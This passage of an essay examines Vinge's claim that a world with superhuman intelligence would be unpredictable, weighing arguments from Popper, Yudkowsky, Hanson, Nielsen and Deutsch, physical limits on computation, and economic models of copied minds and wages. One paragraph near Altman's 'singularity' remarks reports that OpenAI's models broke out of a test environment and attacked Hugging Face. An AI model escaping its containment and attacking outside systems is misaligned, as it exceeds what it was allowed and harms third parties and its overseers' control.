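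Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, thought that companies and markets already combined and recombined human minds in much this way. He observed that if people dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", science-fiction writers might have nothing left to write about, while an economist might notice only a modest increase in GNP. Someone could perhaps forecast that increase correctly without understanding anything about what life had become.

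### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper was not thinking of superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out to refute the view, which he called historicism, that science can discover laws of historical development and use them to predict what comes next. Marxism was his best-known target. His argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
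2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible, and it collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper defended this step in the book's preface, in a passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by saying that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, it would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He claimed to have one elsewhere, and published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. It was meant to show that no scientific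 predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, but this does not show that there will be any. Similarly, a professor who tells his class that they cannot know the answers they do not know has not shown that the exam contains such questions. The article grants that people will discover a great deal that nobody anticipated, and denies only that logic can establish this.

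Vinge's forecast of superhuman minds, if correct, would make Popper's argument apply more widely. Popper said that he had ruled out historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events. In a slow-moving farming society, that extent is small. But superhuman minds would presumably discover a great many things that we do not know. If they made important discoveries every day, the growth of knowledge could influence nearly everything that people care about.

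People can also sometimes predict an invention in outline. According to Mises Wire, some people foresaw television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. They could do this because they already had the ideas of a picture and of sending a signal. As Vinge remarked, a dog could not have done it, and we could not foresee even the outline of a discovery that depended on concepts no human has. Popper's proof concerns a predictor that tries to forecast its own results, and forecasting the results of minds more capable than ours should be no easier.

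On this argument, we cannot predict the content of particular discoveries or anything that depends on them. The argument does not apply to motives, and Popper explicitly allowed conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. He thought economists could test their theories with such predictions. He also accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses outright, because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. The argument therefore falls well short of establishing the strong opacity claim. It does not by itself establish the weak claim either, because it applies to any society that is still learning. It gives us a reason to expect the later world to be harder to understand than the past only if we add superhuman discoverers.

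Relying on Popper also creates a problem for Vinge's defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Popper distinguished laws from trends, which cannot support predictions in the way laws can because they may change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Vinge's hardware curve is such a trend. The blogger ayjay even recommends Popper's argument as an antidote to technological determinism. Anyone who uses Popper's argument to show that we cannot see past the Singularity has to explain how we can see the Singularity coming. Vinge's 1998 wording meets this objection fairly well, because he said only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, which is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed.

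### Yudkowsky's 1998 claim about norms

Even if all four arguments succeed, a forecaster can still reason from some general principles. Perhaps whatever copies itself best will still become common, objects will still take time to move, and rivals will still bargain or fight over scarce resources. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky denied that we could rely on any of these principles.

Yudkowsky had held an extreme view for some time. In *Sites*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that would stress the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than human and explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. In 1998, he answered the question of what that life would be like with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

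People usually imagine the future, Yudkowsky reasoned, by changing one thing about the present world and carrying over everything else by default. He proposed testing any argument about life after the Singularity by asking whether one could program it into an AI that began with no such defaults. He argued that our defaults come from norms we have observed, which ultimately result from evolution, the physics of everyday objects or game theory among mortals. He claimed that none of these three would survive the Singularity.

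Evolution would lose its influence because superintelligent designers could override whatever it had produced. For physics, he used the example of a basketball in flight, which he described as septillions of tiny quantum computers that together work out one simple curve. He thought this hideously wasteful. A superhuman mind could replace the ball with a simulated one and have vast computing power left over. Our knowledge of how balls bounce, or how long it takes to walk home, might then not apply to the world in which minds actually lived. On game theory, he mostly asked questions, such as whether such agents would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would even be more than one of them. The last question relates to Vinge's earlier point about selves that merge.

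Yudkowsky's claim covers almost everything and comes closest to supporting strong opacity. But he dismissed only macroscopic physics, and his basketball example depends on the deeper laws still holding, because the computing power has to come from the matter in the ball. He also did not keep to the claim. In the same comment, he expected the Earth and the Sun to be reshaped into computing elements, and he expected superhuman minds to be better than we are at working out the ultimate good, if there is one. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, offered "a series of educated guesses" about life after the Singularity.

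His views later changed a good deal. In 1998, he declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity, and he warned against building arbitrary goals into an AI. By 2007, Yudkowsky was listing absolute unpredictability as the strong claim of Vinge's school. When his own institute published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), it called him the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI", the attempt to design machines whose goals will remain good for humanity even after the machines have become far more intelligent than we are. That work would have little point unless the goals people choose beforehand could still shape the world afterwards.

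## The case that the claim is overstated or incoherent

Many objections to Vinge's opacity claims come from the 1998 discussion that Hanson edited, and from people who expected superhuman minds to arrive. Some argued that nobody believes the future after the singularity is literally unknowable. Others denied that human minds have the limits Vinge described, or thought those limits mattered less than he supposed.

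### What "unpredictable" can mean

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and argued that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. Nielsen concluded that we can predict the future to some extent whenever we think some possibilities are more likely than others. By this standard, hardly anyone believes the strong opacity claim, because a person who did would have to think that superhuman minds are as likely as not to send signals faster than light.

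Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen commentators, mocked such even-handedness near the end of the debate. In a message that Finney and colleagues reproduce, he claimed to have discovered what would actually happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He said he could confirm, for example, that a superintelligence really would be incomprehensible to humans.

A defender of Vinge can reply that total ignorance is different from equal probabilities. Suppose we know nothing about whether people will survive the arrival of superhuman minds. If we treat survival and extinction as equally likely, survival gets a probability of 1/2. If we split survival into "people govern themselves" and "machines govern people" and treat all three outcomes as equally likely, survival gets 2/3, although we have learned nothing. Someone who is wholly ignorant might therefore do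 better to say only that the probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1. People who expected Clinton to win could also check their methods against earlier elections, but we have no earlier superhuman worlds to check ours against, so we may find one outcome more likely than another without good reason to trust that feeling.

This reply works only where we have no evidence, and physicists have been testing relativity for about a century. Vinge told Gregory Benford that some of the things we regard as immutable barriers may be misconceptions. He may be right about some of them, but a small chance that relativity is wrong about signals is very different from having no idea whether it is.

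Nielsen also thought that Vinge's conception of the Singularity needed three separate hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI:** in the next few decades, AIs will come to dominate every area of life on Earth in which human superiority has mattered.
- **Incomprehensibility:** if such AIs arise, we cannot make predictions beyond that point.
- **Defeatism:** new technologies will make possible anything that the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless.

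Nielsen considered the Dominant AI hypothesis highly questionable, because very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run everything. He gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for President. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition of "dominant". If superhuman minds occupied some niche that people hardly use, much of human life might remain as predictable or unpredictable as before. In response to defeatism, Nielsen said that we still know rather little about what the laws of physics allow, so there would be plenty left to find out.

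Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, though he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck here with us. But his argument does not need everything that Nielsen attributed to him. If superhuman minds took over only scientific research, people could still run their own families and governments, but most new technology would come from thoughts that no human could follow. Vinge also saw value in speculating about what superhumans might be like. He told Hanson that if the takeoff was soft, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

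### Whether the strong claim refutes itself

If nothing useful can be known about the world after superhuman intelligence, then we cannot know that it will be strange. Knowing that would be useful, since anyone who believed it would hesitate to sign a fifty-year lease.

Hanson also argued that Vinge had relied on our knowledge of minds to conclude that this knowledge would fail us. Vinge had applied our current concepts of mind to the future and noticed that the minds there might be very unlike those in ordinary science fiction.

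The claim avoids contradiction if it says that nothing useful can be known about the later world *except* that it will be strange, but Vinge's own arguments do not support this version. He expected strangeness because superhuman minds would think very fast, copy and merge parts of themselves, and design their own successors. These are all claims about the later world, and anyone who accepts them can draw other conclusions from them too. Similarly, a person who cannot read Chinese can see that a page is in a language he cannot read, but he can usually also see whether it is a poem or a table of figures. The weak opacity claim is not contradictory, because we can know quite a lot about something and still understand it less well than we understood earlier things.

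### Abstraction and the single scale of intelligence

When Vinge compares people with goldfish, he seems to rank minds on one scale and assume that no mind can understand one far above it. Hanson thought this ignored most of what scientists had learned about minds. In his view, one mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restrictive systems, which can express only a few kinds of claim, and general ones, which can express a huge range. Goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly. Since people can think abstractly, Hanson saw little reason to believe that nobody could explain a superhuman mind to them.

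Hanson granted that an individual can handle only so much complexity, but he pointed out that groups already manage systems that none of their members fully understands. He also accepted that uploads and self-modifying minds would make the future somewhat harder to see, but he denied that there was a wall beyond which we could see nothing. He wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". If he is right, we would lose the ability to predict details before we lost the ability to predict broad features. We might forecast roughly how much energy a superhuman economy will use long after we have lost any idea of what it will produce.

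Some critics reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. An article from the University of Sydney, written in reply to the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, objects that talk of machines "surpassing" people assumes such a scale. Calculators beat us at arithmetic and dogs beat us at tracking by smell, but it makes little sense to ask whether a calculator ranks above a dog. Vinge's claim, however, does not require a single scale. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon beats the others however the judges weight the events. Likewise, a machine that did better than the ablest humans at mathematics, engineering, persuasion and every other task that mattered would surpass them.

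Vinge himself described a kind of superhuman that fits Hanson's argument about abstraction. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human mind, but beneath that part a vast number of unconscious processes would sift and correlate information, so it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We might then understand well how it makes decisions and still be unable to predict them, just as a loan applicant can understand that the bank clerk follows a computer's credit score without being able to guess the score.

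### Universal computers and universal explainers

Damien Sullivan contributed a message he had originally written against Yudkowsky's belief in "Powers", superhuman minds whose thoughts would always be beyond us. He argued from the universality of computation, as Egan later did. If people can act as universal computers, then a Power differs from us only in degree, as a machine with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. Sullivan had seen nothing to suggest that any mind could differ from ours in kind, the way any computer differs from a wristwatch.

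Sullivan imagined a Power that finds our most advanced theorems obvious because its makers have wired them in, much as evolution may have wired a sense of number into us. It would start where our mathematicians stopped and make faster progress. But he thought a broad-minded human with enough time and data could still follow it. He admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

The physicist David Deutsch has developed this line of thought furthest. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* summarises his book *The Beginning of Infinity* as holding that the world can be explained and that no possible explanation lies beyond human beings. On this view, an AI with general intelligence would also be a "universal explainer", so it would not differ from us in kind. This goes beyond the claim about computers, because a pocket calculator with enough memory might run any program without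 explaining anything, whereas Deutsch's explainers come up with new ideas and criticise them. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch therefore urges people to leave such an AI free to conjecture.

If Deutsch is right, Vinge's favourite analogy, the rise of humankind, fails. That rise was a break no earlier creature could have foreseen, but it came from crossing a threshold that can only be crossed once. A book review on Fourmilab reaches roughly this conclusion. It treats the human mind's jump to universality as a singularity that has already happened, and argues that no model that omits it can predict the fate of the Earth, the Sun or the galaxy.

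The best reply is that limits of time and memory can matter as much as limits of principle. Suppose that understanding a machine means understanding how each of its parts affects each of the others, and that each pair takes a minute. A machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs:

| Parts | Pairs | Time at one minute per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 4 years of 40-hour weeks |
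| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 950,000 years without a break |

People rarely need to study every pair of parts in a machine, because they can usually divide it into modules and study them one at a time. But a superhuman design might not divide this way. If it didn't, understanding it would take much longer than a human lifetime, even for someone who could do so in principle.

The commentator alanf, who defends Deutsch, answers that if people learn to build artificial general intelligence, memory and processor speed will no longer limit what they can understand. Presumably they could then use the same hardware to help themselves think. This may well be true of people who have such hardware, but it does not help anyone forecasting before it exists. As with Egan's patient aliens, following an explanation afterwards is also much easier than working it out beforehand.

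The evidence for universality is also open to doubt, because everything people have understood is necessarily something people can understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes a comment that if humans can't think of something, no human can produce it as a counterexample. Past success in science gives some support to Deutsch's view, but it would look much the same if he were wrong.

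### Predicting enough for one's own purposes

Finney's argument about insects does not depend on people being universal in any sense. Insects probably do not understand anything, so he asked whether the simple model of the world in their instincts successfully predicts people in the model's own terms. A butterfly's model has no term for "collector", but something like "large animal, possible threat" is usually enough.

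People would have far richer concepts for predicting superhuman minds. We could ask whether such minds will want metal, obey conservation of energy or keep their bargains, and our models may be good enough to answer some of these questions.

But insects acquired their models through natural selection, which eliminated enormous numbers of butterflies whose instincts failed. A species can lose most of its members this way and still flourish, but we would have to get our model of superhuman minds roughly right the first time. We would also want to know more than an insect needs to. A cockroach does well if it finds food and avoids being stepped on, while we would want to know whether our children will be free and whether anyone will need their work. Finney's argument therefore counts heavily against the strong opacity claim, but it leaves us uncertain about many of the things we care about most.

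### A limit that moves with the observer

Bostrom had proposed in 1997 to keep "singularity" for explosive change and to call a limit on prediction "the horizon", because that limit depends on who is predicting. He also hoped the milder word would be less likely to discourage thought. In the 1998 debate, Michael Lorrey concluded that nobody would ever reach the Singularity. He argued that our own intelligence will grow as we approach it, so we will see further ahead and will always place the incomprehensible part of the future beyond ourselves. He thought the civilisation growing on the internet was already superhumanly incomprehensible to some people alive in 1998.

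Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the Singularity as a horizon. He also liked that "horizon" suggests ongoing change. But he kept "singularity" because he had doubts about how flexible human minds are and whether identity persists.

Lorrey's argument also does less to restore prediction than it may seem to, because a limit can depend on the observer and still be real. A sailor on deck, with his eyes 2 metres above the water, can see the sea's surface for about 5 kilometres, while one on the mast, at 20 metres, can see it for about 16. The sailor on deck will not know about a raft 10 kilometres away unless he climbs the mast or somebody up there tells him. Similarly, our descendants may find their world quite intelligible, but they cannot tell us about it now.

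Lorrey also assumed that people's foresight would improve about as fast as the world became more complicated. That may be true for people who improve their minds, but he expected others to fall behind, and reassured them that there would always be "niches and reservations" for people of all levels. The horizon would stop moving for the people who fell behind.

### What remained after Vinge's restatement

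Vinge gave up most of what his critics had attacked when he said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson told the list he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. He thought the remaining question was timing, since most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants and their world might be very hard for us to imagine after another billion years of technical progress. Vinge's radical suggestion was that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he expected within decades.

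But Vinge told the list that his restatement did not specify what the world would be like after superhuman intelligence. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle". He had organised the discussion around Vinge because he thought Vinge had a specific concept and a supporting analysis. He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would not elaborate on or defend them.

Vinge had made his claim much easier to defend, but Hanson still gave up a little too easily. If "qualitatively less understandable" means anything, it conflicts with Hanson's own view that people can follow explanations of almost any mind. An engineer in 1800 had never imagined a telephone, but a good teacher could have explained one to him in a few weeks. If the ablest people could not understand some superhuman invention even after years of teaching, the weak opacity claim would be right about that invention, and Hanson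 would be wrong about abstraction. If they could always understand such inventions, progress might become faster and more surprising, but it would not be less understandable in kind.

### The physics behind the metaphor

In physics, a singularity and an event horizon are different things, and prediction fails only at the singularity. According to general relativity, when enough matter collapses under its own gravity, its density grows without limit. Anything that falls into the resulting black hole reaches the singularity after a finite time by its own clock, and the theory cannot be used to predict what happens next. Most physicists conclude that general relativity is incomplete and that a theory that includes quantum effects would replace the infinity with something else.

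The event horizon lies further out. For a black hole of mass *M* that does not rotate, its radius is

*r* = 2*GM*/*c*²,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, this comes to about 3 kilometres. A traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. But he could never come back, and no signal he sent afterwards would reach anyone outside.

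People outside therefore cannot *observe* what happens to him, but they can *predict* much of it, because general relativity still works just inside the horizon. It implies, for instance, that someone who fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would reach the singularity within about a minute. Vinge's own word, "singularity", describes a failure of prediction better than "event horizon", which suggests a failure of observation. We never receive signals from the future, but we predict tomorrow afternoon anyway by reasoning from what we know.

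The metaphor misleads in other ways too. A black hole's event horizon does not retreat as an observer gets smarter, so Bostrom and Lorrey were describing the sailor's kind of horizon. Physicists also suspect that in nature, every singularity of this sort is enclosed by a horizon, which would protect everyone outside from its unpredictable effects. No such horizon would protect us from Vinge's Singularity, which lies in our own future.

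### Altman's event horizon

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His use of the metaphor is closer to the physics than the usual one. He seems to mean that there is no going back, and like a traveller falling into a black hole, he finds the crossing unremarkable, or at least "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

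Altman then made the kind of forecasts that an event horizon is supposed to prevent. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can find new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expected that one person would be able to get far more done in 2030 than in 2020, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" during the 2030s. He also expected that people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

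He could combine these forecasts with talk of a singularity because he thinks of progress as "one smooth curve", which looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it. Something that doubles every year is, in any year, about a thousand times larger than it was ten years earlier and about a thousand times smaller than it will be ten years later, so no year stands out as the point where the curve breaks.

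Altman's forecasts contradict Vinge less than they seem to. In June 2025, Altman thought superintelligence was close but not yet built, so his predictions for the next year or two may concern a time before Vinge's Singularity. His predictions for the 2030s do go beyond it. But he based them partly on history, especially on how people found new jobs after the industrial revolution, and Vinge's argument is that superhuman minds would make such history a poor guide. Altman also conceded that it is hard even to imagine what we will have discovered by 2035. This is close to Popper's view that we cannot foresee the content of discoveries, although Altman is confident that daily life will not depend on them too much.

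A year later, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that Elon Musk had said much the same, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, disagreed. He said the models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself.

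Neither side was applying Vinge's test, the existence of superhuman intelligence. A machine could pass that test while pursuing only the goals that people gave it, and a much weaker one could escape from a badly built enclosure. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that if the transformation is as gradual as Altman believes, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. The word would then no longer mark a particular point in history after which prediction might fail.

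## Predictions from physical limits and economics

We may be able to say what a superhuman mind cannot do even if we cannot predict what it will think. Several of the 1998 commentators tried to set bounds on the world after the singularity in this way, using the laws of physics, which limit every machine, and economics, which applies to anyone who has to compete for scarce things.

### Nielsen's method of exclusion

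Nielsen thought people could learn a good deal about the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies would be. He proposed ruling out, one at a time, things that no technology can do.

Nielsen began with Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity, which implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send a message into the past. Nobody has seen any sign of this, and physicists have other reasons to reject it, so he thought even a dominant AI would very probably be unable to do it.

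In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any machine that copies unknown quantum states. Suppose a machine copies a particle in state 0, which gives the pair 00, and a particle in state 1, which gives 11. A particle can also be in a combination of the two, 0 + 1. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must treat each part of the combination as it would on its own, and it produces 00 + 11. But two true copies of 0 + 1 would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, which is a different state. The researchers needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so even familiar laws can imply limits that nobody has noticed yet.

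In computer science, the Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out what a circuit of simple logic gates will output, given only a compressed description of the circuit. A description a few hundred symbols long can specify more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen wrote that classical and quantum computers have both been proved unable to solve this problem efficiently. The proof holds for ordinary computers that follow fixed rules, but for quantum computers the result depends on an assumption that most computer scientists believe and nobody has proved.

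Results like this concern exact answers to the hardest cases. A delivery company needs only a short route, not the shortest possible one, and a superhuman mind might likewise get most of what it wanted from good approximations.

Wolpert proved in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that no physical computer can correctly predict the future state of every system outside it. So even superhuman minds could not foresee everything.

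### Two ceilings on computation

Some exclusions come with numbers. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat,

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), the minimum is

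1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At room temperature, one watt can power at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures a second. A computer at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, could do a hundred times as many.

This limit applies only when a computer erases information. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. But real computers make errors, and correcting an error means erasing it, so Lloyd expects every real computer to give off some heat.

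Lloyd's own ceiling is harder to escape. He asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could possibly run:

1. A quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant.
2. A logical operation is a change of this kind, so a computer can do at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second, however it divides the energy among its parts.
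3. A kilogram of matter contains *E* = *mc*² ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules.
4. The ceiling is therefore 2 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd warned that engineers might never get near this limit. The computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

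Even the lower figure far exceeds the estimated computing power of all human brains combined. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the top of that range, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁷. If each of those operations took a thousand of Lloyd's simpler ones, a kilogram of ordinary matter at its limit would still have about a billion times the computing power of all those brains.

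The ceiling matters more for problems in which the number of steps grows exponentially. If a problem needs 2ⁿ steps, Lloyd's extreme computer would take about 94 years when *n* is 200 and more than 10²¹ times the present age of the universe when *n* is 300. Better computer design would not help much with such a problem, but someone might find a method that needs fewer steps, unless mathematicians have proved that none exists.

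We can predict little about society from these physical limits. A kilogram of matter has the same limit on computation whether it is used to run a government or a chess program. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future political or economic institutions.

The speed of light would have some social consequences if minds ran fast. A signal takes at least 0.057 seconds to travel the 17,000 kilometres from London to Sydney. To a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, this would feel like almost 16 hours, and the reply would take as long again. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, pointed out that the Earth would feel bigger to such minds and space travel slower. Whatever they talked about, they would have a good reason to live close together.

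### The colonization wave and the silent sky

In 1998, Bostrom made the bolder prediction that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, spreading through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought we could predict this about the world beyond the Singularity with reasonable confidence.

If Bostrom was right, it is odd that we see no such waves. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave would cross it in 200,000 years at half the speed of light, or 10 million years at a hundredth of the speed of light. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so an earlier civilization would have had plenty of time to spread across it. The question of why we see no other civilizations is known as Fermi's paradox.

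Vinge suggested that advanced civilizations might be so strange that we have no way to interact with them. Bostrom disagreed. To explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, strangeness would have to stop every group in every one of them from spreading noticeably, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. By the time of his replies, Vinge thought that self-destruction would explain this absence better than the Singularity does.

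To get from Bostrom's prediction to a sky full of visible colonies, we need four claims:

- Many civilizations arose early enough and near enough to reach us.
- Some of them created superhuman minds.
- At least one of those minds chose to expand.
- We would recognise the result if we saw it.

We see no signs of other civilizations, so at least one of these is probably false, but we cannot tell which from this evidence. Suppose each earlier civilization had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a wave. If there had been a thousand of them, the chance of no wave would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If there had been none, the absence of a wave would be certain. Anyone who thinks life is extremely rare can therefore accept Bostrom's prediction without contradiction.

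Silence is also weak evidence against fast, distant waves. If a wave left the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, at 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would reach us only about 25,000 years after the first light from its departure. Until that light arrived, observers in our galaxy would have seen nothing. And a wave that reached the Earth long ago might have prevented us from evolving, so we should perhaps not be surprised that none has reached us.

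Bostrom's prediction rests only partly on physics. Physics limits the wave's speed, but whether anyone would start one depends on what superhuman minds want.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Bostrom also thought that if there were several competing superhuman agents, one could use economic reasoning to predict some of what they did, though he suspected there might be only one. Hanson has pursued this kind of prediction furthest. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a world run by brain emulations, or "ems". To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell responds to its inputs and run the whole model on a computer. If the scan and the models were good enough, the em would behave like the original person.

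Hanson had worked out the central inference in 1994, using the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload, his earlier term for an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan out of its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than the lowest wage some lawyer upload will accept, someone can profit by making another copy, and each new copy pushes wages down a little. The process would continue even if most uploads refused to be copied, because copies of a few willing ones could supply the whole market.

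In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the resulting wage as the sum of three costs:

wage = hardware + (training ÷ number of copies) + premium

The premium is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. Suppose that a year's hardware costs $1,000, that training one lawyer costs $200,000, shared among 10,000 copies who each work for a year, and that the premium is $100. The yearly wage is then $1,000 + $20 + $100 = $1,120. If a million human lawyers had earned $100,000 each, and clients went on spending the same total, they could now employ about 89 million em lawyers. If the price of hardware halved, the wage would fall to $620. Cheaper hardware lowers pay directly here, whereas cheaper machines usually help the people who work with them. The ems would not be much worse off, since hardware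 is also their main living expense.

Skilled ems would earn little more than others, because anyone could copy the best lawyer as cheaply as the worst. Hanson also calculated that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen. He expected most workers to be these short-lived copies.

Hanson's prediction that wages would fall to near subsistence allows for very different lives. Bayesian Investor, in *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether Hanson means 1 per cent above subsistence or 50, and thinks he hints at 50. If hardware cost $1,000 a year, an em would have $10 left to spend as it liked in the first case and $500 in the second.

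The inference needs several assumptions:

- Engineers learn to emulate brains before anyone builds other machines that can do the same work.
- Factories can produce the hardware quickly and cheaply.
- Enough ems agree to be copied, and they do not organise to keep wages up.
- Governments do not enforce high minimum wages or limits on copying.
- Ems remain enough like us for economists' knowledge of human workers to apply.

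Hanson openly states the assumption about willing and unorganised copies, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib. As for governments, he expects the em economy to grow fastest where the rules are loosest, so that those places soon dominate the world. The first assumption has held up worst. Hanson told io9 that at the pace AI researchers had reported to him, machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas of AI. AI has since advanced far faster, and nobody has come close to emulating a human brain.

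Caplan admires Hanson but attacked the book in a longer review for Econlib (2016). He objected most strongly to Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. Hanson argued that machines might be able to reproduce themselves within weeks or months, since some 3D printers can already make half their own parts in about three days. He also pointed out that the farming economy grew much faster than the foraging one, and the industrial economy much faster again. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of a week to a month. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to raw materials, would slow such growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. His objection does not affect the wage argument much, because copies could undercut lawyers even in a slowly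 growing economy.

Caplan also asked whom people would choose to copy. Employers would presumably prefer humble workaholics with little private life, and if they did, ordinary people would be a poor guide to how ems behave. This objection undermines many details of Hanson's account of em society, but if anything it makes low wages more likely, since docile workers would not bargain hard.

Caplan's last objection was that human property might not be safe. Hanson hoped that people could live on their investments, and that ems would respect their property because ems would depend on the same laws. But ems would live through millennia in one human year. If about a hundred generations of ems passed in that year, and each had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 per cent. This calculation assumes that each generation's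 chance is the same whatever earlier generations did. If the first fifty had left property alone, the next might well be less likely to take it, but Caplan was right that an arrangement would have to be extremely stable to last even one human lifetime.

A forum post, *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?*, questions whether ordinary economics would apply. If uploads could soon surround the Sun with solar collectors, they would control vast new resources, and it would be risky to assume that the rest of the economy would work as before. Bayesian Investor suggests that people might produce superhuman minds by adjusting an emulated bonobo. Hanson's ems are mostly human minds that run fast, so his book describes a world of weak superhumanity and covers Vinge's strong kind much less.

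### Wages when machines can do every job

Recent models that don't include brain emulations lead to similar conclusions about wages. Restrepo, who is on the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, possibly including hospitality or literature, can stay fixed without holding up growth. He proves that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If some bottleneck work were left to people alone, it would stay fixed while the machines' output grew, and additional machines would be worth most doing that work.

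Once this has happened, an hour of human work is worth at most the computing power that it saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

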